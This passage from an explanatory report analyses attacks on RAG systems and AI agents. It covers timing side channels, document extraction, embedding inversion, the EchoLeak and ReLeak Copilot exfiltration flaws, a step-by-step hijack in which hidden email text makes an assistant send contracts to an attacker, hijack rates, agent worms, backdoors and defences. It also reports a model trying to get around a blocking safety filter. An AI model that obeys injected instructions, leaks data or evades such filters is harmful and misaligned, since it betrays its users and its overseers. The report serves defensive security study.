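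A late filter can leak information even when it works perfectly. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked PostgreSQL, a widely used database that can restrict each user to certain rows of a table. For speed, PostgreSQL sometimes runs a user's query over the whole table and removes the forbidden rows afterwards. The time this takes is roughly

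time to run the query on all rows + time to check permissions on the rows that match

If the query matches a hidden row, the second part takes longer. The user gets an empty result either way but can measure the delay. An attacker can therefore ask whether any hidden salary lies between two values, then halve the range and ask again. Twenty questions are enough to pick one value out of a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The attacker can then match the salary to a name with queries that combine several conditions. Espiritu and Cash also attacked two text search programs, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, whose relevance scores depend partly on hidden documents. In some cases they could recover approximate text.

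They did not attack embedding searches, and a person typing English questions into a chat window has far less control over the query than their attacker did. But RAG designers rely on the same row restrictions. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which these restrictions cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but counting leaked documents would not reveal a difference in timing.

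Checking permissions before the search also depends on correct labels. In an experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the permission labels from 12.5% of documents in a system that treated unlabelled documents as open to all. The model then copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Old copies of documents can also leak data. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot revealed the contents of a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted.

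Some designers ask a language model to decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested such a filter, which judged access by the user's role and was right 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter did slightly better. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission decisions should follow fixed rules outside the language model, and the ARBITER result supports that view. A filter that makes the wrong decision about one time in seven is not reliable enough to protect payroll data.

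### Questions that draw out stored passages

An attacker who can only chat with a RAG system can often get it to repeat its documents. The attacker's question combines text that makes the search return interesting passages with a request that makes the model repeat whatever it has received. Tran and colleagues attribute this design to a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues, who used random pieces of web text for the search part when they knew nothing about the stored documents.

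*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) tested the attack on 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people had set up with their own files. The experimenters acted as outsiders with no knowledge of those files. They had each GPT suggest questions about its subject, then used those questions to guide what it retrieved. They extracted stored text from all 25, from 17 with one query and from eight with two. Each query produced about 750 words on average. At that rate, an attacker would need at least 100 queries to copy a 75,000-word staff handbook, and more in practice, because different questions retrieve the same passages. Tran and colleagues describe a 2025 attack that wastes fewer queries by using each leaked passage to write the next question.

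An obvious defence is to stop the model from quoting protected documents. Liu and colleagues tested this on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, each containing three facts for the attacker to recover. Without a guard, the models copied 20-token stretches of protected text in 64.1% to 89.1% of cases. Adding a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document reduced copying to zero.

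The guarded system still leaked facts to an attacker who could send three queries and adjust each one based on the earlier answers. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, it leaked 3.3% of the hidden facts after one query and 48.3% after three. In 42.5% of cases, the attacker could also tell which document the answer had come from. A salary is just as damaging when paraphrased as when quoted, so a guard against copying protects a publisher's wording much better than it protects personal data.

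Other defences make ordinary answers worse or miss some attacks. One system discards passages whose embeddings are too far from the question, which makes it harder to extract text with vague queries. Liu and colleagues report that this reduced copying but also cut the quality of ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13 on ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with a reference answer. A filter that blocked extraction attempts in English still let 7.5% through in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. A more thorough approach changes the architecture so that the model that writes the answer never sees the user's own words next to the protected text, and the user therefore can't tell it to repeat that text.

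The published success rates of such defences are somewhat suspect. Of the 118 papers in the survey, 108 report an improvement, but only 11 tested against an attacker who could send several queries and learn from the answers. Nearly all the researchers tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves. In the experiment with the copying guard, a test that stopped after one query would have measured 3.3% leakage and missed most of the problem.

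Attackers can also combine extraction with model poisoning. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 attack in which Peng and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes the model repeat its retrieved documents when a trigger appears. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who obtains the stored embeddings doesn't need the assistant. The embeddings might come from a stolen backup, a badly configured database or an employee of the hosting company. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) points out that companies often send their documents to an outside service for embedding and store the results in a rented database, so they don't control much of the process.

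An attacker who steals an embedding may be able to recover the text it came from. John Morris and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a program called Vec2Text, although engineers had long tended to treat embeddings as a kind of scrambled text. Vec2Text guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, uses the difference from the stolen embedding to improve the guess, and repeats. The attacker therefore needs to be able to run the same embedding model, which many companies rent or download from a public source. Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts (a sentence or two) exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word, but an attacker looking for a name or a diagnosis doesn't need every word.

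Encrypting embeddings can make them harder to decode into text. One kind of encryption changes the numbers in every embedding but keeps the distances between embeddings, so search still works while a decoder trained on normal embeddings fails. Liu and colleagues report that it cut Vec2Text's score from 83 to 12 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share on a scale of 0 to 100. However, an attacker who collected enough texts and their encrypted embeddings could in principle train a new decoder.

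Deleting a document may leave its embedding behind. To save time, many vector databases only mark an entry as deleted and keep its embedding until someone rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chakraborttii and colleagues, who recovered fragments of text from such entries, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.207. Changing the encryption keys periodically reduced the score to zero.

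A low score can also come from a weak attack. On clinical notes, the same study's attack scored only 0.009 against unprotected embeddings, because the standard decoder works poorly on medical language. This score doesn't show that a hospital's embeddings are safe, since an attacker might train a decoder on medical text.

The path a search takes can reveal which documents resemble each other, but not what they contain. The server running the search can see which entries are visited on the way to a match. In another study in the survey, a server could reconstruct 18.3% of the links between neighbouring documents from these paths alone, and a method that hides the paths reduced this to 6.8%.

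### Testing whether a document is in the store

In membership inference, the attacker already has all or most of a document and tries to find out whether the store contains it. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm. If a clinic's assistant draws on the records of its addiction patients, finding someone's record in the store reveals that person's addiction treatment. Authors can legitimately use the same technique if they suspect that a company has loaded their work into its system without permission.

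An attacker can test whether a document is in the store using only the chat window. In a method described by Tran and colleagues, the attacker blanks out words in the document and asks the assistant to fill them in. If the document is in the store, the search is likely to return it and the model can copy the missing words. In another method, the attacker asks about the document and measures how closely the answer resembles it. Because a model may produce a similar answer from general knowledge, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the same question to a reference RAG system and compare the results. Attackers do considerably better if they can also see the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which some programming interfaces reveal.

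The measured success rates are moderate. Liu and colleagues report that membership inference was right 70.22% of the time in one experiment. A defence that builds the store from deliberately blurred groups of documents reduced this to 53.60%, close to the 50% that a coin toss would achieve. The defence lowered the system's accuracy on its normal task by 2.6%.

That defence uses differential privacy, which gives a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn. Take two stores that are identical except that one contains a certain document. The system satisfies the definition if, for every possible output,

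P(output | document in store) ≤ e^ε × P(output | document not in store)

and the same holds with the two stores swapped. The smaller ε is, the less the output depends on any one document. If the document is equally likely to be in the store or not, an attacker can guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This comes to 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1. For ε = 10 it is 99.995%, which is hardly a limit at all.

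Each query weakens the privacy guarantee. Private-RAG, a system described by Liu and colleagues, answers hundreds of queries with ε at about 10, whereas simply adding up the privacy loss from each query would give about 1,000. It permanently withdraws a document from the search once that document has used up its own privacy allowance. Another system, which set ε between 0.01 and 0.05 while generating text, produced output with extremely high perplexity, too far from normal language to be useful. Different systems apply ε to different things, so these values aren't directly comparable. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak, although real attacks may reveal much less than it would allow.

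### EchoLeak and later flaws in Copilot

The best-known leak in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, chats and files. An outsider could make it send some of that material out of the company by emailing an employee. Security engineers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the message or click on anything.

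The email contained hidden instructions. When Copilot's search brought the email into the prompt, the model followed them. It collected sensitive information from elsewhere in the employee's data and put it into the address of an image, which loaded automatically.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how the attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft's prompt injection filter failed to catch the email. Copilot removed suspicious links from its answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser would load content only from approved addresses, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams address, could fetch content from other sites on request, so in effect a Microsoft service delivered the data to the attacker's server.

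Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service before the details became public in June 2025, and it knew of no attack on a customer. The evidence that no customer was attacked comes largely from Microsoft's own records, because a customer's security team would probably have seen only a request to a Microsoft address.

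It is still unclear why Copilot followed the hidden commands. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that it may have failed to tell them from the user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need records of Microsoft's defences and of the later changes to judge how much risk remains after the fix.

A similar flaw appeared a year later. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. The victim had to click once on a crafted link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which phishing filters were unlikely to stop. The attacker could then obtain emails, meeting details, files and one-time login codes, and might use those codes to get into other accounts.

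The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft called SearchLeak critical, although its CVSS score was only 6.5, and that the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed its servers in early June, before Varonis published the details on June 15, and that customers had nothing to install.

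*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, describes three more zero-click ways to steal data from Copilot, all found by Cato AI Labs. Each attack started with an unread email, which took effect when the employee asked Copilot something. The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or program code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation said that the protected environment for such code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and that Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. The researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

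### Is leakage just an access-control problem?

A RAG system can leak private data when its search ignores who is asking. Checking permissions before the search, so that the assistant can read only what the user may read, stops this kind of leak as long as the permission labels are correct. This is an old problem, and solving it requires no progress in AI.

Extraction is harder to classify. If the permission checks work, an employee who extracts a passage from the company's internal assistant gets text that she could have opened anyway. The main remaining risk is bulk copying, for example by a salesperson who takes the customer list to a competitor. But many companies also run assistants for customers, which draw on documents that customers aren't allowed to read in full, such as a repair manual with internal notes. The company wants the model to use the passage without repeating it. Ordinary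 permissions can't enforce this, because they only control whether the passage enters the prompt. Only 16 of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed considered an attacker who is an authorised user.

Permissions leave the same gap against membership inference, in which a user tests whether the system holds a particular document. She can't test for a document that the search will never return to her, so permissions protect the files she is barred from. They don't protect a document that the system may use to answer her if she isn't supposed to know about it.

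Embeddings need a different kind of protection. Access control on the database keeps most outsiders from reaching them, but permissions on individual documents don't protect against someone who has copied the whole index, or against the company hosting it. Encryption and deleting embeddings promptly matter more in those cases.

A permission check on each document would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was working for an employee who was entitled to read what it retrieved. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that, in general, checking a user's identity before retrieval can't stop hostile instructions inside a document the user is allowed to read.

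One could defend the claim by arguing that access control should cover whoever receives the data as well as whoever reads it. The attacker's server was not authorized to receive any of the company's data, and a rule blocking all traffic to it would have prevented the theft. Such a rule is sound but hard to enforce. Copilot already had a list of approved addresses in 2025, and EchoLeak sent the data out through one of them.

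## What is agent hijacking, and how often does it succeed?

EchoLeak stole data through an assistant whose main job was to answer questions. An agent that can also send email, change files and run programs gives an attacker more ways to cause harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical article from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

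### One hijack, step by step

Suppose an employee in the company's purchasing department asks the assistant to compare this week's supplier quotes and reply to any supplier who left out a delivery date. The assistant searches her mail and adds six emails to the prompt.

Five of them are ordinary quotes. The sixth comes from an attacker and contains a believable price list, followed by a paragraph in white type on a white background. The paragraph imitates a company notice requiring the assistant to send copies of the current supplier contracts to a certain address before it answers any quote. The employee would not see this paragraph if she opened the email, but the model receives it with the rest of the email.

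The model should now compare the quotes and draft the replies. If the hijack works, it outputs a search for supplier contracts instead. The surrounding software doesn't detect the change of task, because the assistant has permission to search files, and it returns the contracts. The model then outputs a request to email them to the attacker's address, and the software sends them from the employee's own account.

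The model then goes back to the quotes, writes to the suppliers who forgot the date, and gives the employee the comparison she asked for. A stranger now has the prices the company pays, and she has no reason to suspect anything unless she looks through her sent mail.

Each of those tool calls could have been legitimate on another day, so a program that checks them one at a time could detect a problem only if it had information about what the employee wanted. The hostile paragraph also stays in the prompt, so it can influence every later decision in the task.

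It can last longer than that if the instruction gets into notes the agent keeps for future tasks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams demonstrated four different successful attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026, none of them against real users. One used poisoned memory, and another targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

### CAISI's tests of an early agent

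CAISI published its first hijacking tests in January 2025. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its hijacking rates are weak evidence about current models. The tests still show how much a rate depends on how testers measure it.

The tests used AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Each scenario combines a task from the user with an "injection task" that the attacker planted in the data. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

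The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the strongest of which worked 81% of the time. The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on the others, so the attacks were not just fitted to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the victim's setup.

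CAISI next looked at five injection tasks that varied widely in severity. In the mildest, the agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In others, it forwarded a login code, ran a malicious program, or sent personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day. In the worst, it emailed the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to a stranger, deleted the originals and the sent email, and sent the user a ransom demand.

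The five tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average on a single attempt, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Stealing a large amount of data had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against neglecting it because the damage would be much greater. Running the malicious program had a high success rate and could cause serious harm, since an attacker who can run a program on someone's computer can then do many other things.

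The testers then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%. That is a much smaller rise than one might expect. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ ≈ 0.9999999993

An attacker would come away with nothing about once in 1.5 billion such series.

The average falls short because attacks succeed more often on some tasks than on others. If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. This is 93% for p = 10%, 22% for p = 1%, and zero for an attack that never works. An average of 80% over five tasks could mean that attacks on four tasks always succeeded within 25 attempts, with an average of 71% on the first attempt, while attacks on the fifth never did. It could also mean that attacks on two tasks had about a 2.7% chance per attempt,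 and so succeeded within 25 attempts about half the time, while attacks on the other three succeeded on the first attempt about 93% of the time.

Differences within a task would have a similar effect, for instance if the phishing instruction always worked with one user request and never with another. In either case, repetition helps an attacker whose email sometimes works, but after 25 failures the attacker would do better to write a different email.

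### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run public competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents, because a small group of testers can try only a limited number of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 22 agents and 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 of them (about 3%) got an agent to break its rules, for example by opening data without authorisation or making an illicit payment.

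The 3% figure combines attempts by skilled attackers and beginners, and it includes the failed attempts that led up to finished attacks. Results from reusing the attacks that worked are more informative. Zou and colleagues compiled a set of the most damaging ones and tested it on 19 models. For most of the forbidden behaviours, the attacks succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 queries. Larger models, more capable models and models that used more computation per answer were not much safer.

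A second competition tested 13 frontier models working as coding agents, as agents that operate a computer, and as agents that call other tools. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded, which again is about 3%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

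Attack success rates varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robustness was only weakly related to capability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. A company that chooses a model by its scores on ordinary benchmarks could therefore get one that is much easier to hijack than a similarly capable rival.

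To succeed in this competition, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply, as with the tidy comparison that the purchasing employee received. The success rates would presumably have been higher if harm alone had been enough. They also mean that users can't rely on the agent's replies to reveal a hijack, even if they read them carefully.

The organisers found general attack strategies that worked for 21 of the 41 behaviours and on models from several developers. CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit a shared weakness in how models follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten a robust model were especially likely to beat a weaker one, but not the other way round. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, because none of them worked on any of the closed models. An attacker who doesn't know which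 model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on the most robust one available, and a company learns little about a strong model by testing it with attacks that have only beaten weak ones.

Automated attackers can succeed more often than human competitors. OpenAI built one called GPT-Red and ran it on an internal copy of the second competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

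### Rates for the models of 2026

The newest figures come from system cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. GPT-Red wrote the attacks, and OpenAI had also used it to train Astra to resist attacks, so the figure measures resistance to a familiar kind of attacker.

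Gray Swan's own test is more independent. It uses 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the behaviours. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 0.21% chance of success, which is Astra's internal failure rate, the chance of at least one success would be only about 3%, so the internal rate can't be used to measure Astra's resistance to attacks from elsewhere.

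Anthropic's models have lower attack success rates on Gray Swan's test. The Decoder reports rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the external benchmark. Comparing Anthropic's 2.0% with OpenAI's 8.5% is risky because the companies may have used different safeguards and selections of attacks. The improvement within each company's own figures is better evidence.

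OpenAI ran a further test on "dots", its always-on agents, which run on Astra and handle email without waiting for a request. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which GPT-Red had written 166 as attacks. GPT-Red had information about the agent's tools and when the agent was supposed to ask for approval. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second version, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on how the agent had handled the previous draft, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

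Zero successes don't rule out a low hijack rate. The 16,600 emails went to only 100 mailboxes, and emails in the same mailbox may not be independent tests, because an agent that has just caught ten attacks may be more likely to catch the eleventh. If 3% of such mailboxes led to a hijack, a test of 100 would still find none about one time in 20. By the same calculation, zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios are consistent with a rate of about 2%.

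Human testers, posing as colleagues, marketplace websites and other agents, also found problems in dots that GPT-Red had missed. Hidden instructions and hostile attachments generally failed, but the testers' early attempts exposed weaknesses in how the agent handled sensitive information and when it asked for approval. OpenAI tightened the rules and retested some of the scenarios. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain. Most require a lot of preparation and either a user who has given the agent a great deal of freedom or advanced techniques across several channels.

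Rates were much higher at the start of the year. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Here too, if the attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working however often the testers repeated them.

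Even a very low rate can matter to an attacker who pays almost nothing per email. Suppose that the company has 300 employees, each with an assistant that fails 0.21% of the time, and the attacker writes to all of them. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one hijack would be

1 − 0.9979³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47

Sending 300 copies of the same email does not give an attacker 300 independent attempts, because an email that fails on one assistant will probably fail on the next. An attacker who uses a model to write 300 different emails comes closer to the 47%.

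### Defences and what they cost

An agent that ignored every instruction in the material it reads would be safe from hijacking but much less useful. An employee may want the agent to follow the installation steps in a manual, or to do what a colleague asks in an email. A hostile instruction can have the same wording as a welcome one and differ only in whether the user wanted it followed. Any defence that depends on recognising hostile text will therefore let some attacks through and block some legitimate work.

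Training the model is the defence that users notice least. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to attack the model and trains the model to keep to its user's task while still doing legitimate work. The training takes computing power but adds no extra step when the agent runs. However, a model that becomes too cautious may ignore the colleague's email, and the protection still depends on the judgement of the model under attack.

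A filter adds a separate check alongside the model, which can examine text before the agent reads it or actions before the software carries them out. OpenAI's Codex has a filter for actions, called Auto-review, in which another model checks certain commands and can block them. Each check takes time and computing power. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for backdoor scanners, because hostile emails are rare in a normal inbox.

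A blocked agent may also look for a way around the filter. In tests by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a refusal from Auto-review in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command, while Astra never did. In Anthropic's February figures, safeguards lowered a persistent attacker's success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter.

Limiting an agent's permissions works even when the model has been fooled. If the company's software had refused to send attachments to any address outside an approved list, the supplier contracts would not have been sent out, but the assistant also couldn't have sent a specification to a new supplier. The company could instead keep the contracts away from any assistant that reads outside mail, but then the assistant couldn't check a quote against the price the company already pays. In both cases the company gives up a specific piece of useful work and can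 decide in advance whether the protection is worth it.

A more elaborate approach is to design the agent to separate trusted from untrusted data. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, proposed one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model extracts facts from the untrusted documents but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces rules about where it may go.

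For the purchasing employee, the program would find the quotes, extract the price and delivery date from each, and write to any supplier whose date is missing. The first model would write this program before any model had read the attacker's email, so the hidden paragraph could not add a search for contracts. That paragraph could still make the second model report a false price. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because nobody can write the program until a model has read the email.

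Human approval is the last defence before harm occurs. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. In tests with ambiguous tasks in realistic workplaces, the policy cut the share of cases with an unauthorised transaction from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Those tests measured the agent's own mistakes, not its resistance to an attacker. A hijacked model might also ignore the policy, which is only text in its prompt. Software that holds back every outgoing message until someone clicks "approve" does not have this weakness.

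An agent may save a person little work if she has to approve hundreds of tool calls, and she will probably stop reading them after the first fifty. Asking her to approve only consequential actions is less tiring, but someone has to decide in advance which actions those are. Even then, the purchasing employee might well approve an email to an address presented as the contracts archive.

Published defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

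It makes sense to combine these defences because they do not all fail for the same reason. Training and filters reduce the number of hijacks, while permissions, separation and approval limit what a successful hijack can do.

### Attacks on real users

Attackers have started targeting agents outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. Both reports are evidence that attackers intend to hijack agents, but neither establishes that an agent paid anyone.

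A case from February 2026 did reach real users. The makers of Cline, a popular coding agent, had a separate AI agent sort the bug reports that anyone could file on their GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make the sorting agent run an attacker's program. The attacker could then get the credentials that the makers used to publish new versions of Cline.

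About a week after Khan made this public, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline. For roughly eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got a second agent, OpenClaw, that they hadn't asked for. People downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the attack and used it against Cline. OpenClaw is not malware, so users suffered little harm, but the intruder could have installed something much worse on the same machines.

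The main victim of a hijacking is not always the agent's user. In the Cline case, the hijacked agent belonged to Cline's makers, and most of the people affected had never used it. Many hijacks may go uncounted because the agent acts through its user's account. For example, the theft of the supplier contracts would look like an employee emailing files in the company's records.

### Spread from agent to agent

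A hijacked agent that can send messages may be able to hijack other agents. To do so, the hostile text must make the agent carry out the attacker's task and also copy the text into something another agent will read. CAISI's phishing task came close to this in January 2025. A hijacked agent emailed everyone its user was about to meet, though the emails were meant to fool people, not their agents.

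In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated an attack that spreads between email assistants that use RAG. They called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. An assistant saved a hostile email in its document store. When it later retrieved that email to help draft a reply, the model copied the hostile text into the reply along with personal data. The recipient's assistant then saved the reply, and the cycle began again. The researchers built the assistants themselves and attacked no real users.

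Such a worm grows if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one new agent on average, and otherwise dies out. If each hijacked agent reaches k others and the attack works on each with probability p, that average is k × p. An attack that works half the time must therefore reach more than two agents from each one it hijacks, whereas an attack that works 0.21% of the time must reach more than 476.

OpenAI tested one step of this process, in which an agent comes across messages that appear to be from other agents. The agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to reveal private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged in 27% of runs and never followed them, and the dots ignored the board. OpenAI had repeatedly revised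 the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of the rate in normal use. The instructions also didn't include passing them on.

Agents that write to each other run on many different models, including old ones. A worm could keep spreading among the weaker agents even if every Astra agent resisted it, provided enough of them were in contact. CAISI's finding about transfer makes this more plausible, since an attack that beats a robust model will often beat less robust ones.

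## How do the three differ from prompt injection and adversarial inputs?

The five terms describe different aspects of an attack. Model poisoning refers to the stage at which the attacker strikes, RAG leakage to an outcome, and agent hijacking to a loss of control. Prompt injection and adversarial inputs are techniques that an attacker can use for many purposes.

A single attack can fit several of the five categories. For example, an email to a company's AI assistant can be a prompt injection that hijacks the agent and leaks documents. Whether the categories are distinct therefore depends on how often they occur separately and whether a defence against one also works against another.

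### The five side by side

The table gives the typical case for each.

| | Model poisoning | RAG leakage | Agent hijacking | Prompt injection | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Training data or weights | Search, chat window or stored index | Usually content the agent reads | The user's message (direct) or content the model reads (indirect) | The item the model has to judge |
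| Time of attack | Before deployment, though the harm comes later | After deployment | While the agent works | After deployment | After deployment |
| Access needed | A way to supply training data or change weights | Often just an ordinary account | A way to get text to the agent | A chat window, or a way to place text where the model will read it | Control of one input; the weights or repeated queries help |
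| Property violated | Mainly integrity | Confidentiality | Integrity, then whatever the tools allow | Any, including misuse | Mainly integrity |
| Persistence | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Until someone fixes the fault; leaked data stays leaked | One task, or longer if the agent stores the instruction | As long as the text stays in the prompt or a store | One input at a time, but reusable |
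| Who can repair it | Whoever controls the weights; a customer can switch models | Whoever runs the store and the search | Whoever sets the agent's permissions, with help from the developer | The developer can reduce it; the company can limit the damage | Whoever trains the model |

An attacker can finish poisoning a model before the company has an assistant. The other four attacks require a working system. Agent hijacking and prompt injection have similar entries in the first three rows because most hijacks start with an injection. They differ more in the last row because a company can't retrain a rented model to resist injections, but it can stop the agent from sending email.

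### Where the pairs come apart

Suppose an employee pastes a supplier's brochure into the first version of the assistant, which only chats. Hidden text in the brochure makes the model leave a product recall out of its summary. This is a prompt injection because the model followed instructions that a third party placed in its input. But the assistant has no tools, so there is no agent to hijack, and any harm depends on what the employee does with the summary. Vassilev and colleagues list similar effects, such as answers that hide certain sources or recommend fraudulent products.

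Agents can also be hijacked without a prompt injection. An intruder on the company's network could edit the agent's configuration file to change the system prompt or redirect a tool, and the edit would affect every agent that shares the file. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this as a separate technique.

Direct injection is a less obvious case. A user might trick a customer-service agent into running commands on the owner's database. The agent is doing what its user wants, and the owner is the victim. If hijacking means turning an agent against its user, this is misuse rather than hijacking.

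RAG leakage often involves no injection. When the intern's innocent question brings up the payroll file, the leak comes from a search error. A thief who copies the stored embeddings never sends the model a prompt. Extraction through the chat window is closer to injection, because the attacker tells the model to repeat what it has retrieved. Vassilev and colleagues note that even then, simply asking can be enough to get the full text of a document the system was only meant to summarise.

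Model poisoning and adversarial inputs differ in what the attacker changes. In the loss J(θ, x, y) from the earlier formula, a poisoner changes the weights θ, while someone who makes an adversarial input changes x and leaves θ alone. If the company deletes an adversarial image, its model is the same as before the attack, but deleting poisoned documents after training doesn't undo their effect on the weights.

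A backdoor attack needs both poisoned weights and an input that contains the trigger. MITRE classes adding the trigger as a way of crafting adversarial data. However, an ordinary adversarial input exploits a mistake the model already makes, whereas a trigger should have no effect on a clean copy of the model, so an investigator who has a clean copy can test the suspicious input on it.

Adversarial inputs and prompt injections usually work for opposite reasons. The spammer's harmless words succeed because the filter misjudges the message. An injection succeeds because the model understands the message and obeys it. The distinction breaks down when an attacker computes the text of an injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that search for a string s to add to a prompt so as to minimise

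−ln p(target | prompt + s)

where the target is the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The attacker can't change a word by 0.007 as one changes a pixel, so the search swaps whole tokens. Such strings can also work on models other than the one the attacker used to find them. A technique called Neural Exec computes strings that make a model carry out instructions in a document, and they can survive a RAG system's cutting and filtering. These strings are adversarial inputs and prompt injections at once.

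### How NIST divides the ground

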